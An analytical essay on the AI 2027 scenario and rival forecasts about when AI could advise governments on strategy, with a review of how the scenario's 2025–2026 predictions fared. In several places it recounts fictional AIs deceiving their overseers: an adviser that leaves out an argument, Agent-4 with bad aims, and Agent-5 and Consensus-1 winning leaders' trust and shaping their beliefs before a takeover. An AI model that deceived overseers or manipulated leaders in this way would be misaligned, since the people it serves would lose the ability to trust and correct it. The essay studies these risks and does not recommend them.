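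Reading the AI's reasoning is more promising for strategy. If an adviser thought of a strong argument for a pause and left it out of its report, someone reading its reasoning could see the omission. In the story this is impossible with Agent-3 and Agent-4, which think in long lists of numbers instead of words. The AI Futures Project expected AI companies to start building AIs that think this way around April 2027, but it was unsure, and said the first AIs to automate research might still think in mostly faithful English. In that case people would notice bad aims much more easily, and the story would be considerably more optimistic.

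But readable reasoning may not last. Even in the hopeful ending, people can no longer fully read Safer-3's reasoning, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to understand it. The best evidence of honesty is therefore for models weaker than the one advising the president.

### A recommended course in which the treaty comes first

The AI Futures Project describes the slowdown ending as its best guess at how people could muddle through with some luck, but it recommends neither ending. It recommends the plan in *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which it published in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

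The plan calls for an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Companies in several countries would work towards superintelligence slowly and safely instead of racing one another in secret. Scott Alexander calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, also describe it as a proposal and not a prediction. Its dates are targets proposed for governments, so they are not evidence of when AI will be able to advise leaders.

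In both endings of *AI 2027*, America and China make peace only after their leaders have come to depend on AI, and the AIs design the treaty. But in Plan A, governments have to act before 2030 to prevent superintelligence from arriving that year, so they make their most important strategic decision without a superintelligent adviser. Weaker AIs might help them, but the leaders would have to understand the deal well enough to judge it themselves.

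A treaty that people negotiate early has the advantage that it cannot be a secret bargain between superintelligences. But people have to get it right with ordinary advice, and *AI 2027* gives reasons to doubt that they would. Its diplomats fail to agree in December 2027 because neither country trusts the monitoring or wants to back down. Axios also pointed to a gridlocked Congress as an obstacle to the plan. The AI Futures Project claims only that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for.

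Plan A would also change who can check the AI. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. In *AI 2027*, the president has to rely on OpenBrain's assurance in August that its AIs are obedient. Outside researchers join the company only in the slowdown ending, after the October vote. With the openness Kokotajlo wants, they might have found the evidence against Agent-4 before the committee voted.

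Ten extra years would let governments see how some strategic advice turns out. A president could compare an AI's forecasts with events over two terms, and some agreements would have time to succeed or fail. That would mainly help governments judge whether the AI is competent. A dishonest AI could give good advice for the whole decade, and in the race ending Consensus-1 deliberately waits longer than it needs to before it attacks. Governments would rely on the outside inspections more than the extra time when judging an AI's honesty.

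### How far the plot decides the timing

A sceptic could object that these scenes are based more on what the plot needs than on forecasting. Leaders have to hand power to AIs if the AIs are to take over without a war, and the AIs have to deserve the leaders' trust if the story is to end well.

The AI Futures Project says it wrote the race ending first, without trying to reach any particular outcome. It then wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful future. For this ending, it started from the same October vote and asked what would most likely keep people in control.

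The objection is therefore much stronger against the slowdown ending. Because the authors had decided that people would stay in control, OpenBrain had to build an honest AI. They acknowledge that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. The ending's date of February 2028 is some evidence of when they thought AI could be good at strategy, but hardly any evidence of when a president could safely rely on it.

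The details of the race ending are also partly guesswork. AI 2027 compares predicting what an AI like Agent-5 would do to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Its authors thought a concrete story would be more useful than saying only that the AI finds some way to win. The fake tool and the charismatic avatar are best read as examples of how an AI might win trust, and something quite different could have the same effect.

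The speed at which officials adopt the AI is harder to defend. In the story, the Defense Department is slow to use OpenBrain's models in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. A year later cabinet members talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and within months it has spread through the military. Part of this is believable, because officials can start consulting a chatbot much faster than a department can buy a weapons system. But a few months is very little time for most of a government to change how it makes decisions. How officials use AI today would be better evidence than any scenario.

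The claim that leaders will use AI advice before they have good evidence of its honesty depends less on the plot. People can see within days that an adviser is useful, but a hidden aim may not show for years, and anyone who waits for proof risks losing to a rival who doesn't. This would be true even if every AI turned out to be honest. OpenBrain's managers, the American government in the race ending and the Chinese government in both endings all use AI advice before they have such evidence. These cases aren't independent evidence for the claim, however, because the same few people wrote all of them.

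The plot also does little to determine whether the vote comes before or after AIs become good strategic advisers. The committee has to decide because a superhuman researcher has appeared, its overseers doubt its loyalty and a rival is close behind. All of that could happen in any year. Whether the members would have a good AI adviser by then depends on how long strategic skill lags behind research skill. In *AI 2027*, such an adviser arrives two to four months too late. *AI 2027* puts research skill earlier because it expects companies to train AIs for research first. Under a different expectation, the committee could have had a competent adviser when it voted.

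## Forecasts that expect a different order

*AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model expect companies to automate coding first and AI research next. They expect AI to develop good political judgment at about the same time as research ability or some months later. Other writers reject parts of this order. Some expect AI to take over ordinary jobs before research, and the head of one AI company gives a single date for every field. Two computer scientists doubt that AI will ever clearly beat trained people at political judgment. Researchers at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, think people could deliberately change the order.

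### Ordinary work before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), they argue that research is worth less than people assume and is also harder to automate.

Between 1988 and 2022, American labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. By official estimates, private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same again for public research. On these figures, research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth (0.4 / 1.9 ≈ 21%). About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management and learning on the job. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor. An AI that could do both kinds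 of work would therefore generate most of its revenue outside research.

This argument shows where AI will earn money, but the order depends more on how hard research is to automate. A company can sell office assistants and still use its best models on its own research first, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* to stay ahead of its rivals.

To show how hard it is to automate research, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that medical scientists do from an American survey of occupations. They judged that an AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others involve work like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running long studies. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires either physical presence or long, independent use of a computer. They reason that an AI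 that could do all of this could already do most other jobs.

A medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, though, because people who train language models work almost entirely on computers and have no tissue samples to prepare. AI research still takes long projects and coordination with colleagues, but the lack of laboratory work leaves much less reason to expect AI to master shop and office work first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its AI models. Coding at an AI company can evidently be mostly automated while people still do most ordinary jobs.

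Erdil and Barnett could accept that figure, because their claim is about fully automating research. They point out that researchers have been automating their programming for decades, with better software libraries and lately with language models, and that science has not sped up dramatically. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. If the remaining parts of research take another ten years to automate, AI could still transform ordinary work first.

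In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Tom Davidson answers part of their doubt about whether automated research could keep accelerating. He concludes that data shortages would probably slow the acceleration but not stop it.

People who agree on this order can disagree widely about dates. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. The person who posted the summary had not heard the recording and did not vouch for it, but the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* supports Erdil's figure. In that episode, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave dates of 2045 or later and expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two, without an intelligence explosion. Both co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad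 automation.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, several waves of job losses would give voters strong opinions about AI long before any vote on slowing research. Officials would also have spent years working with AI, so a secret research project at one company would not take a government by surprise.

They might even have AI advisers by then. Erdil and Barnett thought an AI could do six tasks by reasoning alone. The two closest to a political adviser's work are conferring with health departments about safety standards and advising doctors and officials on medical questions. But Erdil and Barnett were judging only whether a task needs more than language, logic and mathematics, and an AI might be able to give advice long before it can give good advice.

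### One date for every field

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not give separate dates for coding, research and statecraft. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model that think and act 10 to 100 times faster than people.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 sequel, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". By including statesmen, he has AI surpass people in political judgment at the same time as in chemistry and programming. His standard is also higher than that for TED-AI, which only has to match top human experts. If these abilities did all arrive together, a president would never have AI that was brilliant at research but mediocre at politics.

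This is plausible because companies train general models on text about every subject, so an improvement in the underlying model can help with all of them at once. If progress is fast enough, one field may also lag another by only a few weeks, too short a time to affect anyone's decisions.

Slow feedback is again the difficulty. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), which proposes AI tools for understanding and planning, describes a difference even between two parts of strategic advice. How AI would get better at exploring scenarios is less clear than how it would get better at forecasting, because nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until that year.

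To show how far AI has come since 2024, Amodei cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the finding does not help much in estimating when AI will surpass a statesman.

Amodei's date for powerful AI has moved since the first essay. According to the blog post *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. Anthropic predicted early 2027. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei said powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. He added that it could also be "considerably further out".

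By late 2026, the early end of that range looked very unlikely. If Owen and Bye were right in October that AI could not yet automate AI research, it would have a few months to learn to do so and then surpass every living statesman. The end of 2027 is more plausible, since Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by then if there is no deliberate slowdown. Amodei's standard is higher, so the chance of meeting it by then must be lower.

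### No superhuman strategist

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they make two predictions that bear directly on strategic advice:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, with elections as their example. They expect this to be particularly true against teams of people, and especially if the people have simple automated tools.
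- AI will also not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no date or probability, and describe their whole picture of the future as the median outcome. They also admit that their predictions need sharpening. An AI could outperform people partly because human forecasters are often badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen more or less often than that, and because human persuaders run out of patience. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much of an AI's lead they would excuse on those grounds, so a narrow win for AI would not settle the argument.

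Their reason is that some events depend so much on chance that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They call this "irreducible error", and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

A common way to score forecasts shows what this would mean. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

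p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second part. Suppose a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 60% and scores 0.24 on average. A forecaster who says 65% scores 0.2425, only about 1% worse. If human experts are usually this close, even a superintelligence could hardly beat them.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 60% is an average of two equally likely situations, one where the candidate has a 90% chance and one where the chance is 30%. An AI that read enough local news to tell them apart would score 0.15 on average, far better than 0.24. Whether AI can clearly beat people therefore depends on how much useful evidence people overlook. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think this is already happening. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the pair's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified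 or soon to be, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that AIs now beat people at forecasting.

The two predictions come from a broader view of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes little sense to call an AI more intelligent than people who are using AI. Chess is an exception, because calculating speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly improve on the machine, but they think few real tasks are like that. They expect AI to take over more and more tasks while people spend more time specifying and supervising its work. In their view, the best strategist would still be a person or team with good tools. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so it does not cover some of the hardest decisions in *AI 2027*, such as whether to attack Chinese data centers.

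They also doubt that AI could quickly learn to give better policy advice. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but it took more than two decades because every mistake on the road could hurt someone. Trying out economic policies on a real population would be harder still, and societies probably won't let AI companies do it quickly.

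Even a capable AI adviser might not be used in high-stakes decisions for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a more complex system, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer during testing. An AI adviser could similarly do very well in tests on past crises if its training data included their outcomes.

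The prediction about persuasion could come true and still leave open the route to takeover in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly criticize experiments in which people who are persuaded lose nothing, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because such experiments don't show that an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. But in the race ending, Agent-5 helps officials outperform their rivals and shapes what they believe about the risks, without asking them to act against what they see as their own interests.

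Speed is a further problem for their view. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last hundred years of history compressed into ten, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. At that speed, an AI no wiser than a good team of analysts would still be extremely valuable if it could do a week's work in an hour.

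Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the analysts would use the AI themselves, so the best adviser would still be a team that includes people. That is possible, as long as the people have time to understand what the AI tells them.

### An order that people could change

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree with the AI Futures Project that AI could speed up research enormously. Their question is which problems people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve. Some can wait, such as much of the search for new drugs, because later AI will do the work far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that others can't:

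- A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.
- Countries may set lasting rules early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the previous significant one had lasted nearly 60 years.
- Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and even excellent advice might not make the process much faster.
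- Rivals can agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once it has won, it has no reason to share.

A government that waited for superhuman advice would therefore lose some of its options. Similarly, the committee in *AI 2027* has to vote in October, before a good AI adviser exists. But MacAskill and Moorhouse do not accept that the adviser has to come last. They write that there is "nothing fully inevitable" about the order in which people develop and deploy different kinds of AI.

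In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt explain how to change the order. They think extra effort might speed up an obviously profitable application by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already working on it, but might speed up a neglected one by many months or even years. In *AI 2027*, a good strategic adviser arrives two to four months too late for the vote, so a speed-up within the range they give could reverse the order. If the lag is closer to the 21 months that Greenblatt expects between parity in AI research and broad expertise, reversing the order would take a much larger effort.

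#### What someone would have to build

Forethought describes three tools, and thinks basic versions of the first two are already within reach:

- **A forecaster.** A user asks a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, looks up similar past cases and recent news, estimates probabilities and explains the answer.
- **A scenario planner.** The user describes a situation and a possible action. AIs play the main actors, while another acts as a "game master" and decides what their choices lead to. The system repeats this hundreds of times and reports where small changes made a large difference.
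- **An analyst of public information.** For any news story, the system sets out what the people involved stand to gain, which explanations fit their behaviour and what evidence supports each one.

The scenario planner is the closest to what a president would want, and also the hardest to check. If the game master wrongly assumes that governments usually give in to threats, threats will look useful in every simulated crisis. Developers could test it on historical crises using a model trained only on texts that predate them, which would avoid the flaw in the sepsis tool. They could also compare its short-term results with expert forecasts. Forethought acknowledges that such tests can't fully show whether the system models the world accurately or only produces coherent stories.

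The tools would also need material to learn from. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting records of known mistakes in decision-making and saving the notes and conversations that researchers usually throw away. Someone would have to write benchmarks for skills such as negotiation, because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. As AI takes over research, progress will depend heavily on computing power, so AI companies would have to agree to use some of it for these tools instead of for faster coding.

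The next general model may make a specialized tool obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this objection, but say a short-lived advantage could still be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time. That is a good answer for a one-time vote, but it is less convincing for the companies that would have to do much of the work, since they earn far more from coding.

#### Who would have to use it

Forethought expects the main users of the tools to be governments, companies and other organizations. Some person or group inside an organization has to want the tools enough to risk money and reputation on them, even if the tools would help the organization as a whole.

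Adopting AI advisors may be difficult for the American government. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) blames slow adoption on scarce technical staff, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and officials who gain little from trying something new. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which suggests that the military could have good AI advice well before diplomats or regulators do. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up, but a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use.

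Vaintrob recommends letting one agency rely on another's approval of an AI system, paying technical staff more and training existing officials. She worries at least as much about rushed adoption as about slow adoption, because an agency that ignores AI for years and then adopts it in a crisis will have little time to test it. The government in the race ending of *AI 2027* makes roughly this mistake with Agent-5.

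Better tools would not make leaders choose better advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already listen to more impartial experts, but often pick loyal people they know who share their ideology. A politician may want the same from an AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend deciding early how AI advisers should behave, including whether they should challenge the user's views or help a politician pursue narrow self-interest.

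An early start could also help with trust. Officials who had used a forecaster for several years would know which questions it answers well, and they would have begun with weaker models, whose reasoning is easier to inspect. But as with Plan A's ten extra years, the forecaster's track record would be better evidence of competence than of honesty. Forethought also warns that people may come to trust the tools too much, and that schemers could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. It thinks the overall effect would be good but says people should revisit that judgment.

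MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that starting the acceleration earlier might spread it over a longer period and give leaders more time with good AI advice before the hardest decisions. This suggestion conflicts sharply with the pause that Lifland and colleagues want. Starting earlier would help only if the early advice were honest and leaders used it. Otherwise, leaders would just have less time to prepare.

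### The assumption each view rejects

| Forecast | Expected order | Assumption of the coder-first sequence that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | Much ordinary work, then all of research | AI can master research without first acquiring the skills that most other jobs need |
| Amodei | Research and statecraft at about the same time | Skills with quick feedback arrive well before skills without it |
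| Narayanan and Kapoor | More and more tasks, but no superhuman strategist | AI has a lot of room to improve on the best human political judgment |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, and others at Forethought | Advisory tools earlier, if people choose to build them | AI companies' priorities settle the order |

Amodei's disagreement is the least certain of these, because he may have left out lags he considers too short to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with much of Forethought's plan. An AI that only matched a good team of human forecasters would still help the many officials who have no such team, and they could start using it before anyone automates AI research.

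## How the scenarios' early predictions have fared

By December 2026, about twenty months of *AI 2027* could be compared with what had happened. This comparison tests the scenario's pace better than its order of events, because the superhuman coder does not arrive in the scenario until March 2027. Someone who expected a quite different sequence after that could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

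### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means events kept up with the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It stood at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The story's leading company is worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting from the beginning of April to the end of each month gives

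3 months / 7 months ≈ 0.43

In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said the project's own grade was 44%. Grades over such short periods are sensitive to the exact dates used. Counting to the start of June and October instead would give 2/6, or 33%.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | Close to the model, slower than the published graph | 104% or 66% |
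| Annualized revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June | Reached in October | 44% |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | By December, about where the forecasters had thought it was in April | 17% |
| Growth in computing power | Possibly no larger training run than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for an AI to fix. The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that the grades for revenue and valuation averaged 80%.

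The time horizon prediction has two grades because the graph the project shared in April 2025 contained an error. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace on a typical path from the April model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph. The higher grade is the better test of the model, but the lower one is fairer to readers because the graph is what they saw.

The averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65%. Taking the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method, though it would have raised their own grade, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they were more interested in what AI could do with it.

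They also converted the pace into dates. The project measures from April 2025 and places the automation of coding at the start of 2027 in the story, 1.75 years later:

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

At 65% of the story's pace, companies would automate coding in late 2027. Superintelligence comes 2.75 years after April 2025 in the story, so it would arrive in mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected hardware and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

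In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Under the formula, a 75% pace puts automated coding in mid-2027, and a 60% pace puts it in early 2028. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had done fairly well. But business results had also improved. According to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts, valuations had caught up with the scenario's predictions by spring, and revenue had moved further ahead of them.

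### Why the uplift grade was so low

Second Thoughts argued that the 17% grade mattered most, because the takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. On this view, the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a mistake about the starting point. They had assumed that AI was already giving researchers a noticeable boost in early 2025. In July 2025, three months after they published, METR released a randomized trial of AI coding tools. According to the AI Prophecy Index, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, and work with AI tools was 19% slower. After the trial, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate of the boost, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for April.

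An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the forecasters thought that AI made research 1.2 times faster in April 2025 and would make it 1.4 times faster by the end of the year. They then learn that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.23 in December. The speed-up grew by 0.18, close to the 0.2 they had predicted. But in the scenario, the speed-up passes 1.23 within about six weeks, so the pace multiplier is only about 15%.

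The low grade is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI's contribution was growing. It does show that the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping when they wrote the story, which would have mattered to readers in April 2025.

The evidence is also thin. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR's trial was almost the only study that timed people at work, while most other figures came from people's own impressions. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, individual estimates of the speed-up ranged from 30% to 700%. Kokotajlo agreed that better measurements were badly needed and thought the grade was arguably too harsh. The same measure had changed sharply by November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues took METR's new estimate for Anthropic to mean that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the story.

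### Outside checks and objections

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the predictions, chose the measures and did the grading. They published a spreadsheet with their reasoning, but they could have made several of the judgments differently.

Two outside checks of AI 2027 reached different conclusions. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found AI agents behind schedule three and a half months into the scenario, when about 13% of the time to its "country of geniuses in a datacenter" had passed. A few months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario more favorably. It counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025 as three points short of the target and one month late.

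The second check also listed Claude Opus 4.1 at about 80% in August, while the AI Futures Project reported 74.5% for the same model. The higher score presumably comes from a way of running the test that uses more compute, such as letting the model try several times and submit its best answer. Either way, Sonnet 4.5 did not reach 85%, so "one month late" understates the delay.

Readers of the project's own grading objected mainly to the grades for the story's descriptions, most of which Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged to be on pace. One reader asked how predictions about Agent-1, the model that the story's company finishes training in late 2025, could be correct when no such model existed. On the project's graph, Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, and no known model was close to that. The favorable grades make sense only if they mean that real AIs behaved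 roughly like Agent-1 but were much less able to work alone.

Another reader questioned the verdict that AI's ability to help with bioweapons was "on track". The project had based that verdict on OpenAI raising its risk level to "High" and Anthropic adopting stricter safeguards called ASL-3. The reader pointed out that both companies had described these steps as precautions, and that the studies behind them mostly tested how much AI helps beginners. Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet OpenAI's bar for helping beginners. That leaves open whether AI helps experts much, or helps anyone with laboratory work.

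The story is less accurate about the race between companies. Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in something different. The reader also noted that the public was getting new coding models about a month after the companies had them, whereas the company in the story makes great progress with models that nobody outside can use. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. These errors matter for the vote in the story. A company with a lead of a few weeks gives up more by slowing down, but outsiders are also less likely to be surprised by what it has built.

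A commenter on Second Thoughts made the more basic objection that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which things go on more or less normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work. The commenter argued that getting the first right does not make the second likely. The blog argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier predict much the same things until very capable AI exists. Lifland thought this was overstated. He expected useful evidence before then, but worried that people would fail to act on it because none of it would be decisive.

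The objection is partly right. Accurate predictions about revenue in 2025 are no evidence that research taste follows coding by four months. But the early record can still count against the scenario. If AI had progressed at a quarter of the predicted pace, a takeoff in 2027 would now look very implausible.

### The story's 2026

#### Coding and jobs

The story's chapter for early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", which the AI Futures Project called very on-point. Reports from Anthropic support this. In October, Zvi wrote in *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still rising exponentially, and that a small team had built an internal replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub in five months.

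For late 2026, the story predicts turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Zvi's October roundup included Epic Games, a video game company, as an example of a business where people would write very little of the code. That fits the prediction about what AI can do, but a company can keep its programmers even if they stop writing code by hand. Testing the prediction about jobs requires employment figures, and the project had not graded that prediction by August.

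The project did grade its forecast of public attention to AI, and that forecast was its largest error. The survey it had chosen as its measure showed no increase. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. Some readers think the story later underestimates the public's reaction. One commenter on Second Thoughts found it unbelievable that people would lose their jobs on the scale the story describes and stay calm because they receive welfare.

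#### Security

By this time in the story, the leading company has reached a security standard called SL3, which means it is protected against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project judged in August that the real companies had not reached SL3. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against current AI agents, a threat that the standard does not clearly cover. The companies might do better if the standard applied only to theft of the trained models.

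Insiders are also a real threat. Zvi reported in October that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug, so its security did not simply fail. The story's worst security failure, China's theft of Agent-2, is not due until February 2027.

#### China

The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", seems to have been wrong. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The project's forecasters, who say they are not China experts, thought they would have heard if this had happened.

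The forecasters were closer on China's position. Their scenario puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and an analysis using the Epoch Capabilities Index found a gap of about seven months. They also still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

In the story, part of that share comes from smuggled chips, and this has held up too. In November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a report that at least two Chinese data centers were running advanced Nvidia chips that America had not approved for export to China. That same week, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its restrictions. In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens chip controls in August 2027, so American policy may be moving faster than the story on this point, though Chinese policy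 is not.

#### The numbers for December 2026

The scenario's leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026. According to Zvi, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, so it passed that figure early.

The result for valuation was less certain. The story gives a figure of $1 trillion for April. OpenAI's official valuation in spring was $852 billion, but unofficial trading put both OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above $1 trillion. The February grading uses $2.5 trillion as the December target, although Lifland later read the story's figure as $3 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion in April would have to more than double its value in eight months to reach even the lower target.

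Time horizons are probably well behind the April 2025 model. A typical path in that model reaches an 80% horizon of three work-weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take 5.3 more doublings, or one about every six weeks. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would be only about ten hours in December.

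This can be consistent with the grade of 104% for 2025 because the predicted curve is almost flat at first and then bends sharply upwards, so a forecast can keep up with it for one year and fall far behind the next. METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models well, so the horizon may no longer be a reliable way to judge who was right.

### Aschenbrenner's and the companies' dates

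Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published ten months before *AI 2027*, made several claims with dates. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded them two years later. Its author used Claude, an AI, for much of the research and drafting but took responsibility for the grades.

| Claim | Evidence in mid-2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work | On track |
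| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | An earlier audit found the pace "roughly supported" | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Spending ran ahead of his projections | On track, exceeded |
| Open models fade and America keeps a lasting lead | Chinese models three to six months behind | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Strong coding, but no independent research from start to finish | Open |
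| The American government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | More government involvement, but no project | Open |

Aschenbrenner expected the tenfold annual growth to come from hardware and algorithms, each contributing a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year. Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, so a single release could look six months early or late without the trend having changed.

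The first grade seems generous, because a model can score high on set tasks with clear instructions without outpacing a graduate who has to work out what the task is. The scorecard may now be too harsh on revenue. It put Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year well ahead of reality, when the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. After Anthropic's third quarter, the sketch looks somewhat early rather than badly wrong.

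The scorecard's author expected the most disagreement over open models, which anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies locked down because he thought their secrets would give America a durable advantage. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, locking down the companies delays the rival by only those months. A reader objected that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not invest heavily in the leading companies if those companies had no advantage. The author accepted that the claim "open models will fade" could be wrong while the claim about a lasting advantage was still undecided. This is the better reading, because a few months could be decisive in a race like the one in *AI 2027*, where the committee worries about a two-month lead.

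The sequence of milestones depends most on the claim that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. That claim looked doubtful in mid-2026 but much less so by November, when Lifland and colleagues came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

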